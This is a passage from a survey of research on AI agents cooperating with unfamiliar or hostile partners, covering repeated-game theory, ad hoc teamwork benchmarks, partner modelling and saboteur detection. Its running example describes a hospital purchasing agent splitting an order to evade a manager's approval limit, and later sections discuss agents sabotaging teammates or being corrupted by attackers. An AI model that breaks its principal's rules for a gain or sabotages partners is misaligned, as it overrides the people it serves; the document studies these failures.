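Roman and colleagues use the same tally for cooperation and call it risk capital, by analogy with money an investor is willing to lose. Their agent, ARCTIC, starts by assuming that its partner is an adversary. As its winnings above the security value grow, it gives more weight to the possibility that the partner will cooperate in return, and it risks more.

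Under such a rule, the hospital would risk losing 100 on an order only after its dealings with the supplier had earned it 100 more than its floor. A patient exploiter could then take back only what it had already given. The hospital would not need to estimate how many suppliers are patient exploiters, but it would need to know the most it could lose on each order.

An agent with no initial risk capital has trouble starting to cooperate. In 100 rounds of the Stag Hunt, where constant hedging earns about 25 points and full cooperation earns 100, two trained ARCTIC agents scored only 27 each. When each could risk 1 point at the start, they scored 73. The same allowance lowered the agent's score against an adversary only from 24.9 to 24.6. An agent that always expected cooperation to be worthwhile scored 99 with another agent of the same type but 0.3 against the adversary.

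Roman and colleagues also prove that a small allowance can grow quickly if the partner reciprocates in proportion. In a simple case, the safe level of cooperation multiplies by about 1.6 each round, so an allowance of 1 per cent becomes full cooperation in about ten rounds. They acknowledge that their agent has no defence against an unfair split. A partner can keep nearly all the gains from cooperation, as long as it leaves the agent slightly above its security value.

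### Cooperation that depends on a future

The usual protection against an unfair or dishonest partner is conditional cooperation. In Powers and Shoham's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In repeated play, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Two players who use this strategy each get 3 a round.

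Whether a selfish partner cooperates depends on how likely the game is to continue. Let λ be the probability of another round. Against tit-for-tat, a partner earns 3/(1 − λ) in total by always cooperating and 4 + λ/(1 − λ) by always defecting. Cooperation does at least as well when λ is 1/3 or more. If the first defection earned 100 instead of 4, λ would have to be at least 0.98, which means about 50 rounds on average. A selfish supplier that could keep one large prepayment therefore has reason to cooperate only if it expects a long relationship with the hospital that is worth more than the prepayment.

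Cooperation can collapse entirely when players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. Their moves in the round before then have no effect on what follows, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that if a game has only one equilibrium when played once, then repeating it every round is the only equilibrium that is credible at every stage when the game is played a fixed number of times.

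Selfish learners often fail to cooperate even when they will interact many times. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners that each changed strategy only when doing so raised their own payoff. In a game where cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 2, about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. When one learner instead tried to raise the pair's total payoff while keeping the two payoffs close together, most pairs ended up cooperating, because its conditional strategy made cooperation the selfish partner's most profitable choice. But this learner has to know what its partner earns, and the hospital cannot see the supplier's costs.

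Conditional cooperation also makes external regret, a common measure of learning, misleading. External regret compares the agent's payoff with what the best single action would have earned against the moves its partner actually made. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in response to the agent's own cooperation, but external regret treats the partner's moves as fixed, so constant defection looks better. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two learners that minimise external regret each end up earning 0.2 a round, while two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.6.

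### No strategy learns to cooperate with every partner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, use a measure that allows for the partner's reactions. Let V(π, φ) be the agent's long-run average payoff when it follows strategy π and its partner follows φ. Let E be a set of simple alternatives, called experts, such as always taking one particular action. Adaptive regret is

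R(π, φ) = max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ),

where the maximum runs over the experts e in E. It is how much more the agent would have averaged by following the best expert from the first round, with the partner reacting to that expert throughout. Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether any strategy can bring adaptive regret down to zero against every partner.

They begin with a game in which the agent chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and the numbers are the agent's payoffs.

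| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the partner may follow either of two grim trigger strategies. One plays b₁ as long as the agent plays a₁, but switches permanently to b₃ if the agent ever plays a₂. The other plays b₂ as long as the agent plays a₂, but switches permanently to b₃ if the agent ever plays a₁. An agent that knew its partner's strategy could earn 2 in every round. Without that knowledge, no strategy guarantees 2 against both partners, because either first action would trigger permanent punishment from one of them. The agent does best by choosing a₁ or a₂ with equal probability and playing it in every round, which averages 3/2 against either partner and leaves an adaptive regret of 1/2.

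Partners that punish one mistake forever are an extreme case, so Loftin and Oliehoek also considered more forgiving ones. They call a partner flexible if a trial of some fixed length always gives a good estimate of an expert's long-run payoff, whatever happened before it. An earlier algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo achieves zero adaptive regret against flexible partners by testing experts for long enough.

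Many ordinary learners are not flexible. A partner using fictitious play, for instance, responds to how often the agent has chosen each action so far. If the agent has played a₁ for 1,000 rounds, it must play a₂ for more than 1,000 before the partner follows, so the trial has to get longer as the history does.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if permanently committing to an expert leads to the same long-run average payoff regardless of what came before. Such a partner eventually forgives any mistake, but may take arbitrarily long to do so. Fictitious play is open-ended in fully cooperative games.

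Their theorem is that forgiveness of this kind is not enough. With payoffs between 0 and 1, for any N of at least 3 there is a game with N actions per player, and a finite set of experts, such that every learning algorithm meets some open-ended partner against which

R ≥ ½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]².

The number δ can be arbitrarily small. The bound is about 0.06 for 3 actions, 0.32 for 10 and 0.48 for 100, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows. In the game used for the proof, the best expert earns 1 per round, so an agent with many actions may average only about half of what it could have earned by choosing the right action and sticking to it.

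That game pays 1 when the two players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The proof constructs a partner to suit the agent's algorithm:

- If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on it matches only one action, the one the agent was least likely to settle on. The agent usually misses that action and averages 1/N.
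- If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long the agent will stay with its current action. It plays at random for that long and would start matching only afterwards. The agent almost always leaves too early, so every action looks equally poor. The partner makes each prediction more cautiously than the last, so the time needed to evaluate an action keeps growing.

An algorithm may settle in some runs and never settle in others. Let γ be the probability that the agent never settles, and let x be the expression in square brackets. The two constructions then give a regret of at least x − γ and γx, respectively. Even at the value of γ that is best for the agent, the larger of these bounds is x²/(1 + x), which is at least ½x².

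The partner in the proof knows the agent's algorithm completely, so the theorem does not show that such partners are common. For algorithms that only sometimes settle, the partner may also have to compute something no computer program can. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed against all computable open-ended partners. However, a computable partner can defeat the algorithms they cite for learning against adaptive partners, which never stop exploring.

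A partner that isn't hostile can create the same problem. For example, a supplier might offer its best terms only after a long period of loyalty, and require a longer one each time the hospital tries someone else. The hospital would be unable to tell this supplier from one that never offers good terms.

### Assumptions that make cooperation learnable

Any positive result has to exclude some partners. Liu and colleagues prove that regret of this general kind can vanish only if the partner's memory is imperfect. Limiting the partner's memory to the most recent round is not enough, because the partner can use its own moves to store information about earlier events. Their algorithms assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially and that strategies change at a limited rate. A sales agent that keeps full records of every customer may not satisfy these assumptions.

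Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, develop a related idea for a population of socially rational agents, whose payoffs may differ and are private. They make two assumptions:

- Consistency: each member has low external regret over the game, with high probability, whoever its partner is.
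- Compatibility: when any two members meet, both very probably do nearly as well as in some efficient Nash equilibrium.

Consistency rules out a partner that keeps punishing at its own expense. But a newcomer cannot work out how to cooperate from the assumptions alone. Members may begin with a "handshake", a series of moves they use to show each other what they want. A newcomer that gets the handshake wrong may never learn its partner's goals, and cooperation can fail completely.

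Loftin and colleagues therefore give the newcomer records of K earlier games between members, including what each member wanted. The newcomer imitates a member for the first T̃ of T rounds. It then commits to a fixed mixture of actions, chosen so that a partner who responds sensibly will do about as well as before. The partner's expected shortfall per round, compared with its worst efficient equilibrium, is then at most

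2δ + δ(K) + (2(T − T̃)/T + 1)ε.

Here ε and δ are the error and failure probability in the two assumptions, and δ(K) is the error from imperfect imitation, which shrinks as K grows. The newcomer needs far fewer records than it would to imitate a member for the whole game, but it may still need many. With two actions, one possible goal and five rounds of imitation, the formula puts δ(K) below 0.1 only with about 17 million recorded games, though fewer may suffice in practice.

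This result guarantees the partner's payoff. Loftin and colleagues expect that what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent in practical cooperative tasks, but their interests can conflict, as a buyer's and a seller's do over price. The guarantee is also weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only efficient equilibrium of a single round, so the partner is guaranteed a payoff of only about 1 per round, compared with the 3 that tit-for-tat achieves. Most importantly, the guarantee requires the partner to come from the population in the records, which an agent that meets a stranger may be unable to check.

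Moshe Tennenholtz's theory of program equilibrium shows how players can cooperate even if they have no record of each other's past behavior and will not meet again. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both get 3. If one player changes its program to exploit the other, the other defects and the player who changed gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. But each player must be able to read the other's code and know that this code is what will run. Loftin and colleagues assume that agents from different companies will not have such access. Identity checks can establish who runs an agent, but program equilibrium requires knowing what code the agent will run.

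### Harm to others as a separate constraint

All these guarantees concern the payoffs of the agent or its partner, so none rules out the hospital's split order, which left both sides better off. A risk-capital rule would make matters worse, because it would count the $420 saved as winnings and let the agent risk more with the supplier that had led it to break a rule.

Subtracting a penalty from u helps only while the penalty exceeds what a partner can offer. A designer can instead restrict the agent's choices before it maximises anything. Let S be the set of strategies that obey the principal's rules and do not injure third parties. The agent's security value becomes

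v(S) = max min E[u(π, φ)], with π in S.

Since S leaves out some strategies, v(S) cannot be higher than v, and the difference is the loss from the restriction. For the hospital, this loss might be the price of a rush delivery while the manager is away. The split order is not in S, so no discount makes it acceptable.

Deciding what belongs in S is easiest when the harm lies in the agent's own act, such as issuing two orders to avoid an approval limit, and harder when the harm depends on what the partner does next. For example, the hospital's agent may have to tell a supplier when deliveries can arrive, and a thief could use the same information. If S excludes everything that the worst partner could misuse, the agent can share almost nothing and will turn down many honest deals. If S allows acts that are harmless with most partners, the agent again has to judge its partner's intent.

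## Simulation experiments with unfamiliar but cooperative partners

Since no learning method can cooperate with every possible partner, a designer has to choose which partners to prepare an agent for. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork have mostly studied this choice in simulated games, where an agent can play millions of rounds and the experimenter knows what every partner is trying to do. In nearly all of these games the whole team receives the same reward, so none of the unfamiliar partners gains if the agent fails.

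### How agents train for strangers

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, divides the work into three stages:

1. The designer builds a set of training partners, either by writing their rules by hand or by reinforcement learning.
2. The agent plays with partners drawn from this set and adjusts its behaviour to raise the team's score. Usually nobody tells it which partner it has drawn.
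3. The designer pairs the finished agent with partners held out from training. This is cross-play, and the agent can adapt only to what it sees during the game.

Most studies use the same few games, including Hanabi, the foraging game and Overcooked. In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each dish they deliver.

Raw scores can mislead, because some partners are less capable than others. Suppose an agent averages 40 points with a slow cook and 60 with a fast one. If the best possible partner would average 50 with the slow cook and 100 with the fast one, the agent achieved 80 per cent of what was possible in the first kitchen and only 60 per cent in the second. *JaxAHT* therefore scores an agent by the average, over the held-out partners φ, of

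J(π, φ) / J(BR(φ), φ),

where J is the team's score, π is the agent and BR(φ) is the best response to φ, meaning the strategy that scores highest with that partner. The best response is hard to find. Agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored a specialist trained only with the partner in question, so the benchmark had to raise some of its estimates.

An average is a reasonable measure when a bad match means serving a few fewer dishes. It would be a poor measure for the hospital's purchasing agent, which could do well with nine suppliers and lose a large prepayment to the tenth. Testing with many held-out partners is still useful when their intent is unknown, but the tester would need to report the worst result as well as the average.

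### Recognising a past teammate

PLASTIC, a method that Samuel Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, reuses what an agent learned with earlier teams. According to *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023), the agent keeps a model of each past team and the response it learned for that team. It treats the past teams as possible types for its new teammates, finds the most likely type by the same Bayesian updating as Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination, and uses the response it learned for that type. In one test, a chase game on a grid, some of the past teammates were programs that many students had written for an assignment, which probably gave more variety than one expert would have invented.

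Barrett and colleagues also applied PLASTIC to simulated football, where players can stand anywhere and two situations are almost never identical. Mirsky and colleagues explain how one version, PLASTIC-Policy, handles this. For each past team, the agent searches its records for the moment most like the present one and looks at what happened next. Suppose team A's players then spread out, while team B's ran towards the ball. If the new teammates spread out, the agent judges it more likely that they play like team A.

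The Drop-in Challenge at RoboCup, an international robotics competition, also used football, but with physical robots that had to join teammates they did not know. Real robots fall over and lose sight of the ball, so each robot must judge its teammates from poor information. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that treats a fast teammate as a good striker and adapts its own play to suit. A drop-in match is a harder test of perception and adaptation than a grid game, but we can learn no more about intent from it, because every robot on the team is trying to win.

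PLASTIC requires a full view of the situation and of its teammates' actions. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues removed both requirements with a method called ATPO, which they tested on 70 problems from 11 domains. But ATPO relied on complete tables of each problem and handled at most about 4,800 states. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the tables with a neural network that retains information from earlier observations. Their largest world had 970,200 states, and the agent could observe only a five-by-five window of squares. The teams it had to recognise followed just three hand-written strategies, such as heading for the nearest target.

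These methods would help the hospital's agent deal with regular suppliers, whose habits it could recognise within a few messages. But a dishonest sales agent that copied an honest one's style would get the same response as the honest one.

### Predicting what a teammate will do

An agent can also learn a general description of its partner's behaviour instead of matching it to a named team. LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) introduced in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses two neural networks. An encoder turns the agent's own observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers. A decoder tries to reconstruct from that list what the partner saw and did. During training, the method adjusts both networks to reduce the average over time steps of

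(predicted observation − actual observation)² − log p(actual action),

where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the partner's action. After training, the agent discards the decoder and uses the encoder's numbers to choose its own actions. It therefore needs the partner's private information only during training.

In one test, two agents each had to walk to the landmark of their own colour. Each could see only the other's colour, so they had to exchange messages, and the ten possible partners used messages differently. In one game, LIAM's agent was red. At the start, the decoder gave all three colours a score of about 0.3. By step 7, blue had the highest score, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how the partner moved, and after about ten steps the estimate changed to red and the agent turned round. Over many games, LIAM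 identified both its own colour and the partner's action more than 90 per cent of the time after ten steps.

LIAM adapts quickly to its partner, which an agent that meets a stranger needs to do whatever the stranger wants. But the main results come from the same ten partners that LIAM had trained with, so they are better evidence that it can tell known partners apart than that it can handle new ones. The training formula also contains no term for the partner's reward, so LIAM could not distinguish an honest supplier from a patient exploiter that sends the same messages. Papoudakis and colleagues left the study of partners that try to deceive the model to future work.

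Predicting a partner does not always improve teamwork. *JaxAHT* compared LIAM and MeLIBA, two related methods that model the partner, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no separate partner model. All three did about equally well at foraging, and PPO did markedly better in a small version of Hanabi. MeLIBA was well ahead in Overcooked, where one cook may have to carry onions while the other delivers dishes. The paper's explanation is that modeling the partner helps most when the right action depends strongly on the partner's role. In the other games, PPO may learn enough about its partner without being trained to predict it.

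### Teams whose members change

LIAM's decoder has a fixed number of outputs, which suits a team of fixed size. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) studies teams whose members come and go without notice. Its method, GPL, treats the team as a graph with one node for each agent and applies the same learned calculation to every node, so a newcomer only adds a node. GPL predicts each teammate's action, estimates the value of each combination of actions, and averages those values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For example, if a teammate will go to the left shelf with probability 0.7, and going left is worth 10 when the teammate also goes there and 2 when it does not, the average value of going left is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

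In experiments, GPL significantly outperformed several alternatives when the make-up of the team changed. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extended the approach to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The arriving teammates still follow fixed strategies towards a shared goal, so newcomers differ only in how they pursue it.

A company may also have several of its own agents on a mixed team. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, show why training each of them as a lone newcomer is not enough. In their example, three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one player chooses 1. The players the company does not control choose 1 with probability 1/3. If the company controls one player, its choice makes no difference:

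- If it chooses 0, exactly one of the other two must choose 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
- If it chooses 1, both others must choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

A lone agent can therefore learn any strategy from this game. If the company controls two players and gives both the same independent strategy, the team still wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third player chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. The researchers' algorithm, POAM, trains the company's agents together and gives each a LIAM-like model of the rest of the team. It usually learned faster and scored higher than the alternatives in a chase game and in battles from the video game StarCraft II. Following Stone and colleagues, they assume that the players outside the company's control are not working against it.

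The outsiders may also be strangers to each other, like rescue robots from several manufacturers. In *Multi-party Agent Relation Sampling for Multi-party Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zhang, Liang and Wu (2026) trained agents to join two groups that had each learned their own conventions. Their method, MARS, links every pair of agents within a group but only a few randomly chosen agents across groups, so it has fewer relationships to model. It performed best in four of five scenarios and learned faster in the fifth. Using fewer links mattered most in larger teams and made almost no difference in teams of three.

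Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, ask how to divide credit for a mixed team's result. They separate the value that the controlled agents create among themselves from the value that involves outsiders. For example, a controlled robot might earn 2 alone, an outside robot 3 alone, and the two together 10. The controlled robot's 2 is internal cooperation. The other 8, which is the outsider's 3 plus the 5 they gain by working together, is external teamwork. A training method that ignored the 8 would prepare the robot for a closed team.

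The framework uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the total among the agents. The rule follows from requiring that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable agents receive equal shares, and that the shares from two combined games equal the sum of the shares from each. In the example, it splits the joint 5 equally, so the robots receive 4.5 and 5.5. Adding these requirements to POAM and another algorithm helped them learn faster and perform better with unseen partners. But the framework considers only games in which two groups never earn less together than apart, so it excludes partners whose involvement makes the team worse off. The shares also reflect what a partner contributed regardless of its reasons.

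### Conventions that strangers can share

In games of pure coordination, an agent can avoid some misunderstandings without modelling its partner at all. Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed for the lever game and Hanabi, makes an agent's own copy behave like a stranger during training. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and scores unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is one example. Other-Play then looks for the strategy that maximises

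E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy and φ is a symmetry drawn at random for each game. If one player uses a blue hint to mean "discard your first card", the other may see that hint as green, so the private code stops working and training removes it. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine 1-point levers but leaves the 0.9 lever where it is, so the agent learns to choose that one.

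Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods. They also trained some of the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. Hanabi is scored out of 25.

| Method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

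The scores with the training partner are almost identical, so a designer could not have distinguished the methods by those scores alone. The most successful agent also played with 20 people from a board game club and averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for a leading self-play agent. It scored higher in 15 of the 20 paired comparisons and tied in 2.

The drop from 22.07 to 15.75 shows how much easier it is to cooperate with strangers produced by the same method. Other-Play also removes only codes that depend on a known symmetry. One agent treated any colour hint as an instruction to play the fifth card, a code that still works however the colours are swapped. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) notes that Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's number to mean that it is safe to play, and calls Other-Play's score with strangers the previous best.

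Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, no method is better for the partner's designer than using it too, because both want to maximize the same shared score. If a seller gains from a buyer's misunderstanding, the seller's designer has no reason to remove a confusing code.

### Making training partners diverse

Partners usually differ by more than a relabelling of the same strategy, so designers also try to vary the partners themselves. Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a simple way to do this. The designer trains several teams from different random starting points and saves copies of each at different stages of training. The different starting points produce different conventions, and the early copies serve as unskilled partners.

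All these partners learned by raising the same score, so they may miss conventions that this kind of learning rarely finds. Later methods therefore reward a new partner for playing well with its own team and badly with others. However, a partner can earn this reward by recognising outsiders and ruining the game for them. An agent learns little from such a partner because nothing the agent does improves the score.

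Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, try to keep training partners difficult but worth learning from. Their method alternates between creating a new partner that exposes the agent's weaknesses and training the agent with all the partners created so far. It measures weakness by cooperative regret, the best possible score with a partner minus the agent's own score. To stop the new partner from raising regret by being useless to the agent, the method also rewards it for the best score anyone could achieve with it, multiplied by a weight λ. In the simplest version, they prove that this best score is at least

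λ/(λ + 1) · Rmax + 1/(λ + 1) · Rmin.

Rmax is the highest score possible with any partner, and Rmin is the lowest the current agent could get. If these are 100 and 0, a λ of 4 guarantees that some agent could score at least 80 with the partner.

That guarantee applies only from the start of the game. A partner could play well as long as the real agent acted as the partner's ideal teammate would, then refuse to do anything useful once the agent deviated. ROTATE therefore measures both regret and the best possible score from all the situations that arise in training. Wang, Rahman and colleagues tested this correction in a five-round game in which either player could end play at a loss to both. Without it, the generated partner was almost certain to end play in over a third of the 341 possible situations, but with it the probability was close to zero in all of them.

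ROTATE achieved the highest average score on five of six foraging and Overcooked tasks, each with 9 to 13 held-out partners. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with held-out partners that had learned the same way as its own training partners. A high score on such tests may therefore mean only that the training and test partners came from similar sources.

The lead over older methods also shrinks under stricter conditions. The *JaxAHT* benchmark tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and gave the partner-generating methods equal amounts of training. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi each came first on at least one of five tasks, but none came first on all of them. The benchmark suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of computation less carefully. It is unlikely to be biased against ROTATE, because its corresponding author, Caroline Wang, is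 also a lead author of *ROTATE*.

Even training with every possible partner could not make an agent succeed with everyone. Such training helps the agent recognise a partner's behaviour, but the agent still needs time to observe it. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of two agents that each pick one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The agent has to choose before it has seen its partner do anything, so whatever it does, it will sometimes fail with at least one of them.

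Partners can also differ in style while all having the same goal. By dealing with a thousand honest suppliers with different delivery schedules and ways of negotiating, the hospital's agent would learn a lot about suppliers, but nothing about what a dishonest one does after receiving a large prepayment.

### Training without a reason to refuse

Wang, Rahman and colleagues assume that an agent's partners will act in good faith, so they have good reason to exclude useless partners from training. But this also removes most of the situations in which the best action is to stop cooperating. If an agent can nearly always find some way to score well with a partner, it loses points by giving up, so training teaches it to keep looking for a way to work together. The hospital's agent would do the same when negotiating with a supplier that keeps proposing forbidden terms.

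The partners also seldom learn anything about the agent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues observe that most experiments use partners that follow simple rules or fixed, previously learned strategies. Such a partner may be hard to work with, but it cannot learn over several weeks which excuses for a late delivery the agent will accept.

Adding partners that try to minimise the team's score does not solve the problem by itself. *ROTATE* tested a method that trains agents this way. The method did best in the one Overcooked kitchen where each cook could make a dish alone, but it was the worst of the alternatives to ROTATE in foraging and in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish without the other. An agent trained to treat every partner as hostile learns to work alone, which is the under-collaboration that ad hoc teamwork research aims to avoid.

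To refuse selectively, an agent has to distinguish between partners that may look the same. Wang, Rahman and colleagues describe a robot cook that works well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. It may have learned to stop because its designer put safety first, or because its training rewarded it for making another agent look bad. Because the behaviour is the same in both cases, they define sabotage by the objective that produced it. An experimenter can look up that objective, but the other cook can see only that the robot has stopped. Even if a model like LIAM predicted the stop perfectly, the cook might still not know the reason for it.

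Fast adaptation can even make an agent easier to recruit into harm. Suppose the hospital trained its agent with simulated suppliers and scored it on price and delivery time. If one supplier liked to split large orders, the agent would learn this as that supplier's convention, much as it would learn a Hanabi partner's hints. The agent that learned fastest would be the first to break the approval rule. The three-stage method could still serve the hospital if the designer included simulated suppliers that propose forbidden orders, let the agent decline those orders, and scored a correct refusal as a success.

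## Simulation experiments with partners that have different or hostile goals

An agent can learn when to refuse to cooperate only if some of its training partners are not worth joining. Taylor-Davies and colleagues built two games with such partners. Both agents seek the same general kind of thing, such as fruit, but one may seek apples and the other oranges. A few other researchers have put a saboteur in the team.

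### Partners that want something else

Let E be the goals that reward the agent, P the goals that reward its partner, and A the goals that one agent can reach alone. The goals worth pursuing are then

G* = E ∩ (P ∪ A),

meaning those the agent wants and can reach either alone or with a willing partner. Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested three situations, in which the partner shared all, some or none of the agent's goals. Joint goals always paid more than solo ones, so an agent lost points if it ignored a willing partner and also if it waited for an unwilling one.

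In the first game, two agents move on a grid and score at a corner only if they meet there. Each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, and a tile in the centre is worth 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. Once an agent steps on any of these tiles, it cannot leave. The second game is a version of the foraging game with apples, oranges and plums, some of which take two agents to collect. In both games, the agent sees a noisy cue to its partner's goals, given as a list of ones and zeros with random noise added.

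The best way to collect an apple is the same for everyone, but whether to go for apples depends on what both agents want. The researchers' method, GRILL, therefore learns the two things separately:

1. It starts from recordings of agents that follow simple rules, cut into stretches in which an agent pursues a single goal. A neural network gives each stretch one of a few labels and learns to predict the agent's actions from the label. Nobody tells it what the goals were.
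2. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to choose a label, given the situation and the partner's cue. The first network carries out the choice.

A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's actions, much as LIAM does. The researchers compared both versions with PPO, LIAM and OMG, which models the partner's next subgoal. They trained each method 20 times, ran 1,000 games per situation with every trained agent, and measured the scores against those of a program that knew everyone's goals.

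An agent could make three kinds of mistake: pursuing a goal worth nothing to it, pursuing a joint goal its partner did not share (over-collaboration), or passing over a joint goal they did share (under-collaboration). In the corner game, every method scored close to the all-knowing program when the goals overlapped fully or partly. With no overlap, every method did much worse, mainly through over-collaboration. PPO chose the right tile less than 30 per cent of the time.

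The methods differed more clearly in Foraging. Both versions of GRILL scored far above the others in all three situations, and GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time. The other methods made all three kinds of mistake. GRILL almost eliminated the first two, but it under-collaborated slightly more than the other methods.

Predicting the partner's actions helped most when the cue was poor, because an agent that already knows what its partner wants gains little by studying its behaviour. In foraging, GRILL-M scored 5.5 per cent higher than GRILL with the usual noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.22. With a standard deviation of 1, which hides most of the difference between a one and a zero, GRILL-M scored 95.2 per cent higher. Without any cue, it scored 142.6 per cent higher.

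The cue's errors were random and centred on the truth, whereas a supplier's agent chooses what it reveals about its goals. The corner game also had no penalty for a wasted trip, so a corner worth 1 is a better bet than the centre whenever the probability that the partner will come is above 0.2. If a wasted trip lost the agent 10 points, that probability would have to exceed about 0.93. An agent trained without the penalty would learn to take chances on partners that would be too risky for the hospital.

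### Serving a goal without judging it

In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues study agents that aim only to help their partners, without knowing the partners' goals. Their method, STUN, trains the agents for many possible goals. During play, it compares the partners' behaviour with recordings of agents whose goals are known, estimates the partners' goal from the closest matches, and has its agents pursue that goal.

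STUN's agents played StarCraft II battles with partners that put different weights on keeping their own units alive and on damaging the enemy. On one map with eleven kinds of partner, STUN averaged 2.31 points, compared with 2.07 for the best helper with a fixed style. In a separate chase game, the partners changed goals every 20 blocks of play, and STUN's agents adapted within 5 to 10 blocks.

STUN addresses how to infer a partner's goal, but not the separate problem of deciding whether to serve it. If the hospital used such a method, its agent might work out that the supplier wanted a quick sale without the manager's approval, and then help the supplier get one. This problem does not arise in the experiments, because the enemies are a separate team and every partner's goal is assumed to be worth serving.

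### A saboteur in the team

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) restates the usual definition of ad hoc teamwork, which excludes hostile partners.

Fujimoto and colleagues want agents to distinguish a saboteur from a weak partner, and note that an adversary might secretly control a team member. They propose that a designer specify how often adversaries join, how much they differ from each other, and how the agent's reward should depend on their number and type. A test would also need its own definition of success for cases where some partners are probably working against the team. Their paper is a short argument without experiments, and the only earlier work they found on the problem was by Shafipour and Fallah.

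In *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary*, Shafipour and Fallah (2021) put seven robots on a simulated 20-by-20 grid to collect boxes. Five followed fixed rules, such as choosing the heaviest box they could lift. One was an adversary that tried to stop the others from reaching boxes, and one was a learning agent that did not know which robot was the adversary.

The learner's method, OEATA-A, keeps 100 guesses about each robot's skill and field of view for each rule the robot might follow. Each guess predicts which box the robot will collect next. When the robot collects a box, the method rewards the guesses that were right and replaces those that fail repeatedly. Each time anyone completes a task, the method also raises a suspicion counter for every robot for which it has no successful predictions. It treats any robot with a counter above zero as the adversary.

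Over 100 runs per setting, OEATA-A identified the adversary significantly better than an alternative based on POMCP, a standard planning method, and the team finished sooner. OEATA-A's error fell as the number of boxes rose. Shafipour and Fallah conclude that the error converged to zero, but the scale on their error plot runs only from 0.3 to 0.7.

The suspicion rule does not make the distinction that Fujimoto and colleagues ask for. A slow but honest robot may have collected nothing by the time a teammate finishes the first task, which would raise its counter, and the paper describes no step that lowers it. The rule could not wrongly clear an adversary in this experiment, because the adversary could move or stand still but could not lift a box. It would clear a cleverer saboteur that collected a few easy boxes in a predictable way.

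### Teammates that may be corrupted

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) considers a team of agents that trained together, one of which may have failed or come under an attacker's control. A Byzantine fault is one in which a component keeps running but may do anything. Each agent has a hidden type θ, which is 0 if loyal and 1 if corrupted. An adversary chooses a corrupted agent's actions to make the team's score as low as possible.

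Li and colleagues distinguish two aims for the loyal members. The first, called *ex ante* robustness, uses only the prior probability of each combination of types:

maximise Σ p(θ) · min V(θ).

V(θ) is the team's expected score, and the minimum is over everything the adversary might do. The second, *ex interim* robustness, replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability of θ given the history H.

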